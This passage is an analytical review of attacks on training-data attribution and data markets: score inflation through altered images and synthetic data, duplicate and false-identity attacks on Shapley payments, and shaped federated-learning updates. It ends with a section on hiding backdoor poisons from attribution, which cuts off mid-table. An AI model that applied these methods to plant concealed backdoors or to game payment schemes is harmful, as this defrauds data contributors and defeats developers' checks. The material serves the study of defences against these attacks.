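A rough calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that the scores for a test example follow a bell curve centered on zero, and that an attack widens the spread of 100 of the 11,000 scores but leaves their average at zero, so the altered examples are no more helpful on average than before. Widening their spread by 13% would still double the provider's compensation share, and widening it by 43% would raise the share to 0.0477, the Shadow Attack's best result. Attribution scores often include more extreme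 values than a bell curve does. In that case, the provider would need a larger increase in spread to get the same gains, but widening the spread would still raise the share.

It is unclear whether this happened in the experiments. If it did, the altered examples should also be unusually common at the bottom of the rankings. The compensation share can't show this because it counts only the top 100 places.

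The share also counts all paid places equally. One payment rule that Deng and colleagues simulated gives a piece at rank r a weight of 1/r. With 100 paid places, first place would receive 19% of the payment for an output under that rule, compared with 1% under an equal split. A provider with a few extreme scores could then earn considerably more than it would under an equal split.

### Did the altered examples influence the model more?

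Wang and colleagues don't report the retraining effect of their altered examples in the appendix either. Their test with Data Shapley comes closest to measuring it, but they don't detail how they computed the Shapley values. If they trained models on different groups of data, a higher value would be evidence of a larger real contribution. Researchers often use shortcuts instead, such as replacing the model with a nearest-neighbor classifier whose Shapley values are quick to calculate.

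It would be natural to suspect that the estimators simply overstate the influence of strange examples. In some models the error goes the other way. *Rescaled Influence Functions*, which appeared in 2025, reports that ordinary influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing data when a model has about as many parameters as training examples or more, even in logistic regression. Linear regression shows why outliers could be especially prone to this. There, the exact effect of removing an example on a prediction is

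exact effect = influence estimate / (1 − h)

where h is the example's leverage, between 0 and 1. With h = 0.5, the real effect is twice the estimate, and with h = 0.9 it is ten times as large. An attack that increases an image's leverage could thus raise its real influence even faster than its score. The linear formula doesn't carry over exactly to classifiers, but it is enough to show that a suspicious rise in score isn't proof of a fooled estimator.

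The missing measurement would have taken little compute in the smallest of these experiments. Logistic regression on 11,000 small images trains in seconds, and with a strongly convex loss it reaches the same solution from every random start. Retraining without each of the 100 altered images, and repeating this with the original versions, would have measured each image's effect with nearly no noise. The same test on ResNet-18 would take many runs per image to average out the noise.

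### Pseudoinverse images and memorization

Do and colleagues' pseudoinverse attack targets the memorization score, which doesn't depend on a test set. The seller doesn't have to train or query a model. For color images, the seller inverts each color channel separately.

An image can be treated as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength. The strong patterns carry the broad shapes, and the weak ones carry fine detail and noise. The pseudoinverse turns each nonzero strength s into 1/s and swaps rows with columns. If three patterns have strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1, their new strengths are 0.1, 1 and 10. The pattern that was weakest now dominates, and the shape a person would recognize has almost disappeared.

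The theoretical argument for the attack depends on sensitivity, which is how much the result of a calculation can change when one entry in the data changes. Inversion has unlimited sensitivity near zero. For example, changing a number from 0.01 to 0.001 moves it by less than a hundredth but changes its inverse from 100 to 1,000. Do and colleagues prove a theorem about algorithms that keep memorization low, and conclude from it that an accurate model without a formal guarantee of stability can be manipulated by highly sensitive transformations.

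The theorem is weaker than this conclusion. It constructs one algorithm with low memorization scores and shows that, for some query, its answer on the sample can be far from the true answer for the population. It doesn't prove that every accurate training algorithm has examples that a seller could exploit, and it doesn't involve pseudoinverses of images. The attack also rescales the image at the end, which removes the unlimited growth that made inversion look promising. The theory is best understood as the source of a good guess, and the evidence for the attack comes from the experiments.

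Those experiments include real memorization scores, which take a lot of computation because they require training many models with and without each image. Do and colleagues trained 100 models per scoring run, on three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs of animals and vehicles). The table shows their results for VGG-11, an older type of image network. The gains are increases over the average score of unaltered images.

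| Dataset | Average score of unaltered images | Gain with 10 altered | Gain with 100 altered | Gain with 1,000 altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| SVHN | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

On CIFAR-10, the average score rose from 0.23 to about 0.66 with ten altered images, but only to 0.32 with 1,000. The gains also shrank on the other two networks with more altered images, although the gain for MNIST on the compact network MobileNet-v2 was 0.34 with both 10 and 100 altered images before falling to 0.19.

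There are at least two possible reasons for the decline. Pseudoinverse images of the same class may be so similar that a network trained on 999 of them learns a general rule and labels the last one correctly, which would give that image a low memorization score. Alternatively, the network may train too briefly to learn many of the strange images at all. Do and colleagues trained for only five epochs on MNIST and ten on the other datasets. The score is a difference between two probabilities, and the published averages don't show which of the two changed.

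If a buyer paid in proportion to the memorization score, a seller would earn more in total by altering more images, even though each image would earn less. On CIFAR-10, the total extra payment would be proportional to 10 × 0.43 = 4.3 for ten images, 100 × 0.23 = 23 for 100, and 1,000 × 0.09 = 90 for 1,000. The buyer wouldn't detect the attack from test accuracy, which was 76.4% on VGG-11 with 1,000 altered images (2% of the CIFAR-10 training set) and 76.8% without an attack.

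### When a proxy rewards data that the model never learned

Real memorization scores take so much computation that a data market would probably use a proxy that is faster to compute. One candidate tracks how confident the network is in an example's label during training, and gives high scores to examples the network learns slowly. Earlier researchers found that such proxies correlate well with memorization. Do and colleagues' tables contain a good test of whether the correlation survives an attack, although they don't discuss it in those terms.

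Besides the pseudoinverse, they tried replacing images with pictures from an unrelated dataset. For MNIST, they used photographs of clothing and kept the digit labels, so a shirt might be labeled "7". The next table compares the gains on VGG-11 measured by the confidence proxy with those measured by real memorization.

| Altered images | Method | Gain in the confidence proxy | Gain in real memorization |
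|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Clothing | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| 100 | Pseudoinverse | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | Clothing | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | Pseudoinverse | 0.76 | 0.20 |

The two scores have different scales, so the proxy's 0.80 isn't directly comparable with a memorization gain of 0.02, but the order of the methods can still be compared. With 1,000 altered images, the proxy ranks clothing above the pseudoinverse, while the real score for clothing hardly rises. Memorization requires that training on an example changes the network's answer, and the networks probably never learned to call the shirt a "7". An example that a network never learns has low confidence throughout training, and the proxy can't distinguish it from one that the network learns late and then remembers.

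A seller paid by this proxy could earn more by supplying mislabeled pictures of clothing, though nearly all of the increase in score would be estimator error. The pseudoinverse, by contrast, also substantially raises the real score. A good correlation on clean data is poor evidence of robustness because slow learning and memorization tend to occur together in ordinary datasets, and an attacker only has to find examples for which they don't.

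### The objection that the images look wrong

A pseudoinverse image looks nothing like a handwritten digit, so a buyer could reject it on sight. Do and colleagues reply that such images may still be useful, and cite research on compressing datasets into a few synthetic images that can train a network even though they mean little to a person. They add that manual inspection doesn't scale, especially where a model's performance depends on large numbers of individually subtle or redundant examples.

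The reply about scale is less convincing for this attack, because a buyer can start by inspecting the images due to receive the most money, and the attack puts its images among them. In a test with 100 altered images on ResNet-18, the pseudoinverse images ranked on average at the 99th percentile or higher for two of the three proxies on MNIST. The top 1% of MNIST's 60,000 training images is 600 pictures, which one person could inspect in an hour. Software could probably do it faster, since the pixel statistics of a pseudoinverse are unusual. Do and colleagues report that test accuracy wouldn't expose the attack, but a determined buyer is unlikely to rely on test accuracy alone.

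Wang and colleagues' attacks are harder to dismiss in this way because the altered images look as good as the originals and have correct labels, and a high score for a clear photograph of a dog wouldn't surprise anyone. But these attacks have a smaller effect, and the provider has to know more about the trainer's data or have access to the model.

### Why crossing the decision boundary wasn't enough

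Do and colleagues also tested small changes using DeepFool, a standard method that moves an image toward the nearest boundary between two classes and stops just after the classifier changes its answer. With 10 or 100 altered images on ResNet-18, the three proxies changed by only −0.03 to +0.01, although one might expect a network to have to memorize images so close to the boundary. This result seems to contradict the Outlier Attack. Starting from images that were already near the boundary helped a little, but DeepFool was still much less effective than the pseudoinverse.

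Part of the explanation is that the two groups measured different things. An influence score depends on how training on an image affects the network's results on the test examples. Memorization depends on whether the network must train on that image to label it correctly. DeepFool changes an image just enough to fool one trained network. A newly trained network has a slightly different boundary, so it may label the altered image correctly without having trained on it, in which case it doesn't need to memorize the image. The pseudoinverse doesn't depend on the position of any boundary, so it works equally well on a new network.

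The size of the change to the image also matters. DeepFool stops as soon as the model's prediction changes, when the correct class still scores almost as high as the predicted one. The Outlier Attack is designed to raise the loss, and a provider can keep altering the image past that point as long as it looks unchanged. An image that the old model confidently misclassifies is more likely to remain difficult for the next model.

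Finally, the two groups measured success differently. Do and colleagues report the average change in score, in which a small shift looks negligible. Wang and colleagues count places in the top 100 of 11,000, where a small shift in the extreme scores can make a large difference, as the bell-curve calculation shows. DeepFool images might also win extra paid places under an influence function, and Outlier images might barely change a memorization score. Running both measurements on the same altered images would settle this, but neither group did so. Do and colleagues also didn't measure real memorization for DeepFool, so their null result applies only to the proxies.

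### Larger models and music

The largest model and dataset that Wang and colleagues tested were ResNet-18 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes of small photographs. Do and colleagues went somewhat further in two small experiments. In the first, they applied the pseudoinverse to ImageNet photographs for a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network, and the confidence proxy rose from 0.02 to about 0.87. In the second, which used news articles and the language model BERT, they applied a different inverse that reverses the numbering of word pieces. In a vocabulary of 30,000, piece 2,000 becomes piece 28,000, which turns an article into a string of unrelated fragments. The confidence proxy rose from 0.04 to between 0.39 and 0.61, depending on how many articles they altered.

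Neither experiment measured real memorization. Since the same proxy gave high scores to clothing that VGG-11 hardly memorized, its scores here may only reflect that the transformers didn't learn the scrambled examples. The other proxy for the vision transformer, based on the curvature of the loss, rose only from 0.01 to between 0.03 and 0.04. These results show that inversion can inflate a proxy's scores on more modern architectures, but they show little about the real influence of the scrambled data.

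Music is the field where attribution is closest to affecting payments, but attacks on music models are only starting to appear. *Investigating Domain-Specific Attacks on Data Attribution* (2026), a student project, uses knowledge of music instead of optimization to attack models that write symbolic music, which is a sequence of notes and other events rather than recorded sound. Symbolic music can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can, so the project looks for changes to chords, motifs and arpeggios that raise the attribution scores. The abstract reports that simple strategies of this kind were effective and suggests that similar ones may work for text and code, but it gives no figures for the size of the effect.

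If the result holds up, attackers would need less skill. A musician could learn that adding a certain arpeggio tends to raise a song's royalties, and apply the rule without running any code. This would also be harder to call manipulation, because an arpeggio is a legitimate musical choice and may teach the model something that listeners want to hear. The same edit could exploit the estimator in one song and be a useful contribution in another, and the only way to tell which would be to retrain the model.

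Realistic music generators require too much compute to retrain. *ARIA* (2026), a framework for checking attribution in music, compares scores with published retraining results on a small symbolic model, but the same comparison was computationally infeasible for the three-stage audio model in its second experiment. A researcher who inflated scores on such a model could count the extra paid places, but could not directly check whether the altered recordings had influenced the model more.

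There appear to be no public tests of these attacks on a large language model or a commercial image or music generator, and it isn't clear whether the attacks would be easier or harder there. With more training data, each new example changes the model less, which helps a provider who plans changes using an older version of the model. The cut-off for payment also becomes stricter. If the trainer pays for the top 100 of a million examples instead of the top 100 of 11,000, the 13% increase in spread that doubled the share in the bell-curve calculation would multiply it by about five. But a large trainer usually removes duplicates and low-quality files before training, and it may convert images and audio to another format, which could erase small changes. A large model may also be better at learning unusual examples individually, so that their gradients shrink by the end of training. Results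 from federated learning don't settle the question, because an attacker like the one Gao and colleagues studied also takes part in the training.

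## Inflating a contributor's total through copies, false identities and shaped updates

A provider that is paid for all its data together can raise its total without altering any images, by uploading the same data several times or spreading them over accounts that seem to belong to different people. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) uses the term Sybil attack for one user acting through several false identities. In federated learning, where participants send model updates instead of data, a participant can also raise its total by shaping the updates it sends.

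### Two sellers with the same data

*A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2019) describes a market where shops might sell records of their foot traffic to a logistics company that wants to forecast demand. The company pays for the improvement in its forecast, and the market divides the money among the sellers by Shapley value. Suppose the only sellers, A and B, hold identical data. Whoever joins first brings the whole improvement, and each is equally likely to be first, so each gets half the money.

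Now A uploads its data again as a new seller, A′. Each of the three identities comes first in a third of the orders, so A and A′ together get two thirds and B gets one third. The forecast hasn't improved and the company pays no more than before, so A's gain comes entirely from B. With m identities, A receives

m / (m + 1)

Four identities would bring A 80% of the money, and ten would bring it 91%.

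Like the Shapley value, any rule that pays equally for identical data and always distributes the full sum has this problem. If the sum is 1 and each of the m + 1 identities gets x, then (m + 1)x = 1, and A, who controls m of them, collects mx = m/(m + 1). A more accurate attribution method wouldn't help, because identical data should get identical scores. A top-k rule has a similar weakness, since copies of a top-ranked example could fill the next paid places unless training on them shrank the gradient they share.

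Agarwal and colleagues prove that a market with anonymous sellers can't both distribute the full sum and make copying unprofitable. In their proof, sellers A and B hold the same data, and A also sells a copy under a false identity, A′. If the third seller were instead an honest one, C, who happened to hold the same data, fair treatment would give each seller a third. The market can't distinguish the two cases, so it must also pay A and A′ a third each. A therefore receives two thirds of the sum, up from half without the copy.

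A market could give up anonymity and check who owns each account, but one owner can register several companies. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call this a shell company attack and show that a provider can profit just by splitting its data. Suppose A and B each have 200 different photographs of huskies, and any 100 of them are enough for the full improvement. If A divides its photographs between two companies, the three sellers are again interchangeable, and A's companies collect two thirds. A search for duplicates would find nothing, because A uploaded each photograph only once.

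Lee and colleagues propose a group valuation for a fixed collection of data and say it is the only one that prevents gains from splitting. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) points out that near-duplicates and synthetic variants fall outside that setting, because a provider who makes them adds new items instead of dividing existing ones.

### What the Banzhaf value changes

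A contributor's Banzhaf value is the unweighted average of its marginal gains over all subsets of the other contributors. When A and B hold identical data, A's marginal gain is 1 for the empty set and 0 for the set containing B, so its Banzhaf value is 1/2. If A adds a copy under a second identity, each of the three identities has a gain of 1 for the empty set and 0 for the other three subsets, so each has a value of 1/4. A's two identities still total 1/2.

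The next table continues the calculation for more identities. The last column rescales the Banzhaf values so that they add up to 1.

| A's identities | A's Shapley total | A's Banzhaf total | B's Banzhaf value | A's share after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 4/5 |

Copying is no longer profitable if the market pays out the unscaled Banzhaf values. But A's first copy still halves B's income and costs A nothing, so A may make one anyway if they are competitors. The market also keeps a quarter of the money after the first copy, so it has little reason to look for copies. If it rescales the values to distribute everything, A's share necessarily rises to two thirds, as under the Shapley value, because rescaling restores both conditions of the general argument.

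Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, extend the analysis to contributors with different data. They make two assumptions. Returns diminish, so a contributor adds no more to a large group than to a smaller group inside it. And a copy adds nothing to a group that already has the original. They then write a contributor's payment as

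payment = Σ α(c) · z(c)

where z(c) is the contributor's average gain to groups of c others and α(c) is the weight that the payment rule gives to groups of that size. The Shapley value weights all sizes equally, while the Banzhaf value favors medium-sized groups because there are more of them.

In one of their examples, a contributor adds 3 on its own, 2 on average to one other contributor and 1 to a group of two, so its Shapley value is 2. If it submits a copy of its data under a second identity, the weights on these three amounts change from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and its total rises to 7/3. This happens because a contributor with more identities is more likely to have one near the front of a random order, where its data add the most. As the number of copies grows, the total approaches 3, the value of the data on their own, with each copy adding less than the one before.

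In the same example, the Banzhaf total stays at 2 after the first copy. With k copies it is (k + 1)/2ᵏ times the original, so it starts to fall with the second copy. A contributor's leave-one-out score, which counts only the gain to the full group of others, drops to zero as soon as they make a copy. Han and colleagues prove that a rule of this kind resists any number of copies if and only if copying never increases the total weight the rule gives to groups of up to p others, for any p.

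They also construct a "Robust Shapley value" that gives small groups less weight. With the two identical sellers, A's first copy would reduce A's total payment from 1/2 to 1/3 and B's from 1/2 to 1/6, so A would still receive two thirds of the total payout.

Rescaling also causes problems when sellers aren't identical. Under Han and colleagues' assumptions, a first copy cannot reduce A's rescaled Banzhaf share. A's total stays the same, and the copy makes a random group more likely to contain A's data already, which can only lower what the others add. With more copies, A's share may fall if the others' data are different enough from A's. Any guarantee for the Banzhaf value therefore depends on the market leaving some money undistributed.

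Han and colleagues tested the rules on forest-type records and two sets of photographs, with three to five honest contributors and one who copied. The copier's share rose under the Shapley value in every setting, but not under the Banzhaf or Robust Shapley values. The leave-one-out scores were sensitive to randomness in training. The two assumptions held approximately, since average gains fell as groups grew and copies added almost nothing to groups that already had the data. The plots show the copier's percentage of all payments, which Han and colleagues say follows the same trend as the actual amounts. The example of the two identical sellers contradicts this, because A's Banzhaf total stays at 1/2 while its percentage rises.

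### Penalizing similar data

Agarwal and colleagues keep the Shapley value but reduce the payment for data that resemble other data on sale. Seller i receives

Shapley value of i × exp(−λ × total similarity of i to all other data)

where similarity runs from 0 to 1 and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They prove that λ = ln 2, which halves the payment for each identical dataset on the market, is enough to make exact copies unprofitable, apart from a small sampling error. With this λ, A and B start with 1/4 each. After A makes a copy, its two identities receive 1/12 each, so its total falls to 1/6.

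Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek (2019) object in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* that the penalty also affects sellers who never copied anything. Half of the money goes undistributed even before A cheats, because the market can't tell whether two honest sellers hold the same data or one seller has two names. When A then adds a copy, B's share drops from 1/4 to 1/12, so B loses more than A does. Agarwal and colleagues leave open which rule would protect against copies while holding back the least money.

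A seller may also be able to disguise its copies. Agarwal and colleagues suggest the cosine of the angle between two data streams as one measure of similarity. Suppose A's stream records deviations from average foot traffic, which sum to zero. If A adds a large constant to every value in the copy, the cosine between the copy and the original is almost zero, yet a regression with an intercept makes the same forecasts from either. The three identities still have Shapley values of 1/3 each, but the market now applies almost no penalty to the copy. With λ = ln 2, A would receive 1/6 for the original and almost 1/3 for the copy, about twice what it earned honestly. The market could subtract the average from each stream first, but A could then look for another disguise. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it covers only exact copies.

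The Banzhaf value needs no similarity measure, so this disguise wouldn't help against it. Han and colleagues also consider slightly altered copies. Suppose an altered copy adds at most ε to a group that already has another version, and is worth as much as the original to every other group. Altering k copies then gains the contributor at most (k + 1)ε more than leaving them exact. This bound is useful when the alterations are trivial, but a paraphrase or a new synthetic image may add value of its own.

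Another approach, which *A Survey on Data Markets* attributes to Xu and colleagues, values data by its "volume", a measure of diversity that exact copies don't increase. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* notes that this approach doesn't address splitting or paraphrasing. Diverse data also isn't necessarily useful, since random noise can be very diverse.

### Charging every identity a fee

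Ohrimenko and colleagues make false identities expensive by requiring every party that supplies data to their market to also buy a model. Their main example is hospitals that pool scans to train a diagnostic model. Each party pays in proportion to how much the shared model improves on the one it could have trained alone, and the market divides these payments among the parties. A hospital that joins again under a second name must pay again.

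Suppose either of two hospitals could reach 60% accuracy alone, and together they reach 90%. Each pays 30 for its 30-point improvement, then gets 30 back from the pot of 60, so neither gains nor loses money. If the second hospital joins again under a false name, that identity also pays 30 and the pot grows to 90. The market divides the pot in proportion to Shapley values, defining a group's value as the accuracy of its model plus the sum of its members' improvements. Under that definition (with a value of zero for no data), the honest hospital gets half of the pot, or 45. The copier's two identities also get 45 but have paid 60, so the copier loses 15 and the honest hospital gains 15. If the market had charged no fees and used Shapley values to divide the accuracy of 90, the copy would have raised the copier's total from 45 to 50.

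Ohrimenko and colleagues prove that a party can't gain by copying its data in such a market, but they assume increasing returns, meaning that data become more valuable as the group grows. They justify this by saying that the parties' data complement each other. Under that assumption, even the plain Shapley value doesn't reward a copy. For example, a classifier might be useless until it has both A's pictures of cats and B's pictures of dogs. Whoever joins second adds all the value, so each gets half. If A adds a copy, B adds all the value unless it joins before both of A's identities. That happens in a third of the possible orders, so A's total falls to a third. Copying doesn't help in larger groups either, because Han and colleagues' formula for the gain from one copy changes sign when returns increase.

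The theorem therefore covers the cases where copying was already least tempting. Ohrimenko and colleagues say that their assumption is sufficient but not necessary, and the hospital example is consistent with this, since it has diminishing returns and the copier still loses. In a small test on handwritten digits, an honest party held images of 0 and 8, while another party held images of 2 and 8 and copied its data up to four times. When the market valued groups by accuracy alone, the copier's combined Shapley value rose with each copy. With the new definition, the combined value stayed equal to the honest party's, and the copier would have had to pay its fee several times.

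This market and the analysis by Han and colleagues both assume that copies don't change the model. Ohrimenko and colleagues tested this with ten parties, each holding 1,000 images of one digit. Even when one party made 50 copies, overall accuracy fell only slightly. Repeatedly copying the images of 4 made the model a little worse at recognizing 0, so the assumption is only approximately true.

The larger limitation is that every contributor must want the model. Hospitals might want it, but most songwriters whose music trains a generator are only selling data. A market could charge them a registration fee instead, but the fee would have to exceed the expected gain from a false identity, and a fee that high could drive away small contributors.

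### Shaping updates in federated learning

In federated learning, data providers, called clients, keep their own data, which makes exact copies harder to find. In each round, a central server sends the current model to the clients. Each client trains it on its own data and returns the change in parameters, called an update. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more data, and starts the next round with the new model. To score the clients, the server can measure how much their updates improve accuracy on a test set, compute each client's Shapley value for the round, and add these values across rounds.

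A client can choose its update as well as its data. *ACE* (2024) formulated an attack in which one or more malicious clients directly alter their updates to maximize the contribution the server measures. Gao and colleagues instead describe an attacker that trains normally, but on a mixture of its own data and synthetic images designed for the same purpose. They call this latent optimization because a pre-trained generator produces the images from a short list of numbers called a latent vector.

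In each round, the attacker generates a small batch of images and labels them with classes that are rare or missing in its own data. It then adjusts the latent vector z to reduce

L(z) = [1 − cos(g, r)] + | ‖g‖ − ‖r‖ | + CE(z)

Here g is the gradient from training on the synthetic batch, and r is a reference for how the shared model is currently changing. The first term rewards images that push the model in the direction of r. The second keeps the size of that push close to that of r so that it doesn't stand out. CE(z) is the ordinary training loss, which keeps the images classifiable by the model as members of their classes, though they needn't look realistic to a person. The attacker then trains on the real and synthetic images together, limits the size and deviation of its update, and sends it to the server.

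The published description is unclear about what the attacker knows. Gao and colleagues' threat model gives the attacker access only to the shared model, whose latest change can serve as r. But their full algorithm, as described, takes r from the median of the honest clients' updates, which a client wouldn't normally see. If the experiments used the median, the attacker had more information than the threat model allows. The printed formula also compares the reference with the loss gradient, although training moves against the gradient, so a minus sign is probably missing.

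### Ten clients, before and after

Gao and colleagues tested three image networks (ResNet-18, WRN-28-10 and VGG16) on CIFAR-10, SVHN and the clothing dataset FashionMNIST. In the main experiments, each of the ten clients held about 3,000 images from some of the classes, and the attacker was the client that ranked last without an attack.

| Dataset and network | Attacker's share | Rank after attack | Model accuracy | Change in points |
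|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.055 → 0.168 | 2 | 76.75% → 77.59% | +0.84 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 0.000 → 0.076 | 6 | 70.12% → 77.23% | +7.11 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.000 → 0.116 | 4 | 71.57% → 69.66% | −1.91 |
| FashionMNIST, ResNet-18 | 0.000 → 0.074 | 6 | 73.11% → 72.23% | −0.88 |
| FashionMNIST, WRN-28-10 | 0.000 → 0.089 | 7 | 64.45% → 60.07% | −4.38 |
| FashionMNIST, VGG16 | 0.000 → 0.107 | 5 | 73.19% → 69.62% | −3.57 |
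| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 0.000 → 0.093 | 6 | 84.11% → 81.20% | −2.91 |
| SVHN, WRN-28-10 | 0.000 → 0.095 | 7 | 75.67% → 77.74% | +2.07 |
| SVHN, VGG16 | 0.000 → 0.126 | 6 | 83.52% → 81.13% | −2.39 |

The attacker rose from last place in all nine tests but reached the upper half of the ranking in only three, fewer than Gao and colleagues' summary suggests. The attack also raised the attacker's share in separate tests with 7, 12 and 15 clients. It helped low-ranked clients most, while clients near the top gained little, perhaps because they had fewer missing classes to fill.

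The shares are harder to interpret than the ranks because of how Gao and colleagues calculate them. They subtract the lowest client's contribution from every client's and rescale the results to sum to 1, so the lowest client gets zero however much it contributed. Suppose three clients have raw contributions of 10, 11 and 12, which become shares of 0, 1/3 and 2/3. If the first client's contribution rises to 11.5, its share rises from 0 to 1/3, and the second client's falls from 1/3 to 0 although its contribution hasn't changed. Some of the apparent damage to honest clients may come from this calculation. The starting share of 0.055 for a client in last place doesn't fit the procedure, unless it is an average over several runs.

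### Was the model as good as before?

Gao and colleagues require a successful attack to keep the model's accuracy within a small tolerance, but they never give the tolerance a value. They describe the accuracy as staying within a narrow margin, and as "nearly unchanged" in their conference summary. This fairly describes two of the nine results, which moved by less than one point. The average change, ignoring its direction, was 2.9 points. With WRN-28-10, accuracy rose by 7.11 points on CIFAR-10 and fell by 4.38 on FashionMNIST, so the claim fails for that network.

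The tables don't report the spread across repeated runs, so noise may account for part of this. Two later tables seem to include the same attack by a client that started in sixth place, but they list accuracies of 73.94% and 76.94%. That gap of exactly three points could be noise or a misprint. Either way, changes of two or three points in the main results are weak evidence that the attack helped or hurt accuracy. The claim that it leaves accuracy unchanged is just as uncertain. The attack does seem much less harmful than flipping the attacker's labels or sending random noise, which lowered accuracy in every test, by between 4.9 and 16.1 points.

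### Other attacks, and trimming as a defense

Gao and colleagues also adapted Wang and colleagues' Shadow and Outlier Attacks to federated learning. The next table shows the final rank of attackers that started in second, sixth or tenth place, and the model's accuracy in each case.

| Starting rank | Shadow | Outlier | Latent optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 (71.92%) | 5 (67.47%) | 1 (73.59%) |
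| 6 | 5 (73.88%) | 7 (69.12%) | 4 (76.94%) |
| 10 | 6 (72.75%) | 8 (68.85%) | 4 (74.39%) |

The Outlier Attack lowered the rank of the clients that started second and sixth. Unusual images may raise an influence score in centralized training, but here the server rewards updates that improve accuracy, and training on images chosen because the model gets them wrong is a poor way to produce such updates. The Shadow Attack worked moderately well for the client in last place. In all three rows, the attack that earned the highest rank left the most accurate model, and the one that earned the lowest rank left the least accurate. The evaluator may therefore have been rewarding updates that were at least partly useful.

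Gao and colleagues tried to detect the attack with geometry-based trimming, in which the server discards updates that lie far from the rest. They measured precision, the fraction of discarded updates that came from the attacker, and recall, the fraction of rounds in which the server caught the attacker. Discarding one of the ten clients' updates at random would give 0.10 for both. Trimming scored 0.00 for both on CIFAR-10, and at most 0.02 for either on FashionMNIST and SVHN.

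Trimming did worse than chance because the attacker's updates resembled the group's more closely than many honest ones did. Honest clients whose data covers different classes push the model in different directions, while the attacker pushes it in the common direction and limits the size of its update. In the two tests with a precision above zero, nearly all the discarded updates came from honest clients. A client with rare and valuable data may be especially likely to look abnormal, so a server that relies on trimming could lose some of its best contributors and keep the attacker.

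### Manipulating the score or supplying missing classes?

The change in accuracy also equals the change in the attacking client's retraining effect, which is its real contribution to the finished model. As with the altered photograph earlier, this is because the model trained without the client is the same whether or not the client attacks.

The client therefore deserved a higher score on CIFAR-10 with WRN-28-10, if a repeat of the experiment confirmed the gain. On FashionMNIST, the client rose from tenth place to seventh, although a payment based on the finished model should have fallen.

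The Shapley value could still be correct in the second case, because it also counts what a client would add to smaller groups. Other clients usually have the classes missing from the attacker's data, so synthetic images of those classes could help a group without those clients but add nothing when all ten take part. The attacker would then gain much as seller A does, by duplicating what others already supply, but with generated data instead of copies. This can't be the whole explanation, because the attacker's score also rose in the one leave-one-out test that Gao and colleagues report in detail, and duplicates don't raise leave-one-out scores.

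Another of their experiments tests the shaped update without the synthetic images. A client that only sent an update in the reference direction rose from tenth place to seventh. It gave the server no information about missing classes, so that rise looks like manipulation. With the full attack, the client rose to fourth and the model's accuracy was 75.39% instead of 72.63%, so the images may justify some of the additional credit. But when Gao and colleagues raised the attack's intensity in steps to four times the normal level, the attacker's share kept growing while accuracy hardly changed, so the other participants would have gained very little from the additional payment at the higher levels.

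Gao and colleagues don't report an obvious control, which would be to give the client the same number of real images from its missing classes. If the real and synthetic images raised the client's score and the model's accuracy by similar amounts, the synthetic images would be a reasonable substitute for real data. If both raised the score equally but the synthetic images improved accuracy less, the evaluator would be flawed.

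The generator's origin also matters. Gao and colleagues trained it on the same kind of images as the task, so it may have added information that the ten clients' data lacked. A client that built the generator from its own additional data would be contributing something of value, but if it had downloaded a public generator, the server could have used the same one without paying the client.

The buyer may be paying for more than accuracy. Gao and colleagues mention a group of hospitals that could reimburse each member for helping a model detect rare conditions. A hospital that trained on invented scans would be misrepresenting its patients even if the model improved, and the other members couldn't check because the scans never leave the hospital. The group would need a separate way to verify where the data came from, since real and invented scans that produce the same update receive the same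 score.

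## Hiding harmful training data from attribution

Someone who plants harmful training data wants it to get a low attribution score, so that a developer who traces a bad output to its causes won't find and delete it. In a common attack, the attacker creates a backdoor by adding poisons, which are examples that train the model to give a chosen answer whenever the input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. The model behaves normally on other inputs, so its test accuracy doesn't reveal the backdoor.

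Removing most of the poisoned training examples may not stop an attack. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested a data filter on ToxicTextCLIP, an attack on models that match images with text. The filter found 91% of the poisons in the main comparison. In a follow-up test, the attack still succeeded 79% of the time after only the detected poisons were deleted, compared with 1.6% after all of them were deleted. The only direct way to test a cleanup is therefore to retrain the model and try the attack again.

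### How an extreme example escapes an influence function

In linear regression, the retraining effect equals the influence estimate divided by one minus the example's leverage. To see why, suppose the model predicts y as θᵀx and training minimizes half the sum of squared errors. The Hessian of this loss is A, the sum of x xᵀ over the training set. Let r be the trained model's error, y − θᵀx, on the example we want to remove.

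At the trained parameters, the gradients of all the examples cancel. Without the example, a gradient of x r is left over, and the Hessian becomes A − x xᵀ. Because the loss is quadratic, multiplying the leftover gradient by the inverse of the new Hessian gives the exact difference between the parameters with and without the example:

exact difference = (A − x xᵀ)⁻¹ x r

The influence function does the same calculation with the old Hessian:

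influence estimate = A⁻¹ x r

To compare the two, multiply A⁻¹x by the new Hessian:

(A − x xᵀ) A⁻¹x = x − x (xᵀA⁻¹x) = (1 − h) x

The example's leverage is h = xᵀA⁻¹x. Because (A − x xᵀ)⁻¹x equals A⁻¹x / (1 − h), dividing the influence estimate by 1 − h gives the exact effect on any prediction.

Suppose nine training points all have x = 1 and y = 0. A line through the origin with a slope of 0 fits them perfectly. An attacker then adds one point that tilts the line to a slope of 1. The table shows two points, either of which would do this.

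| Added point | Leverage | Model's error on the point | Retraining effect on the slope | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
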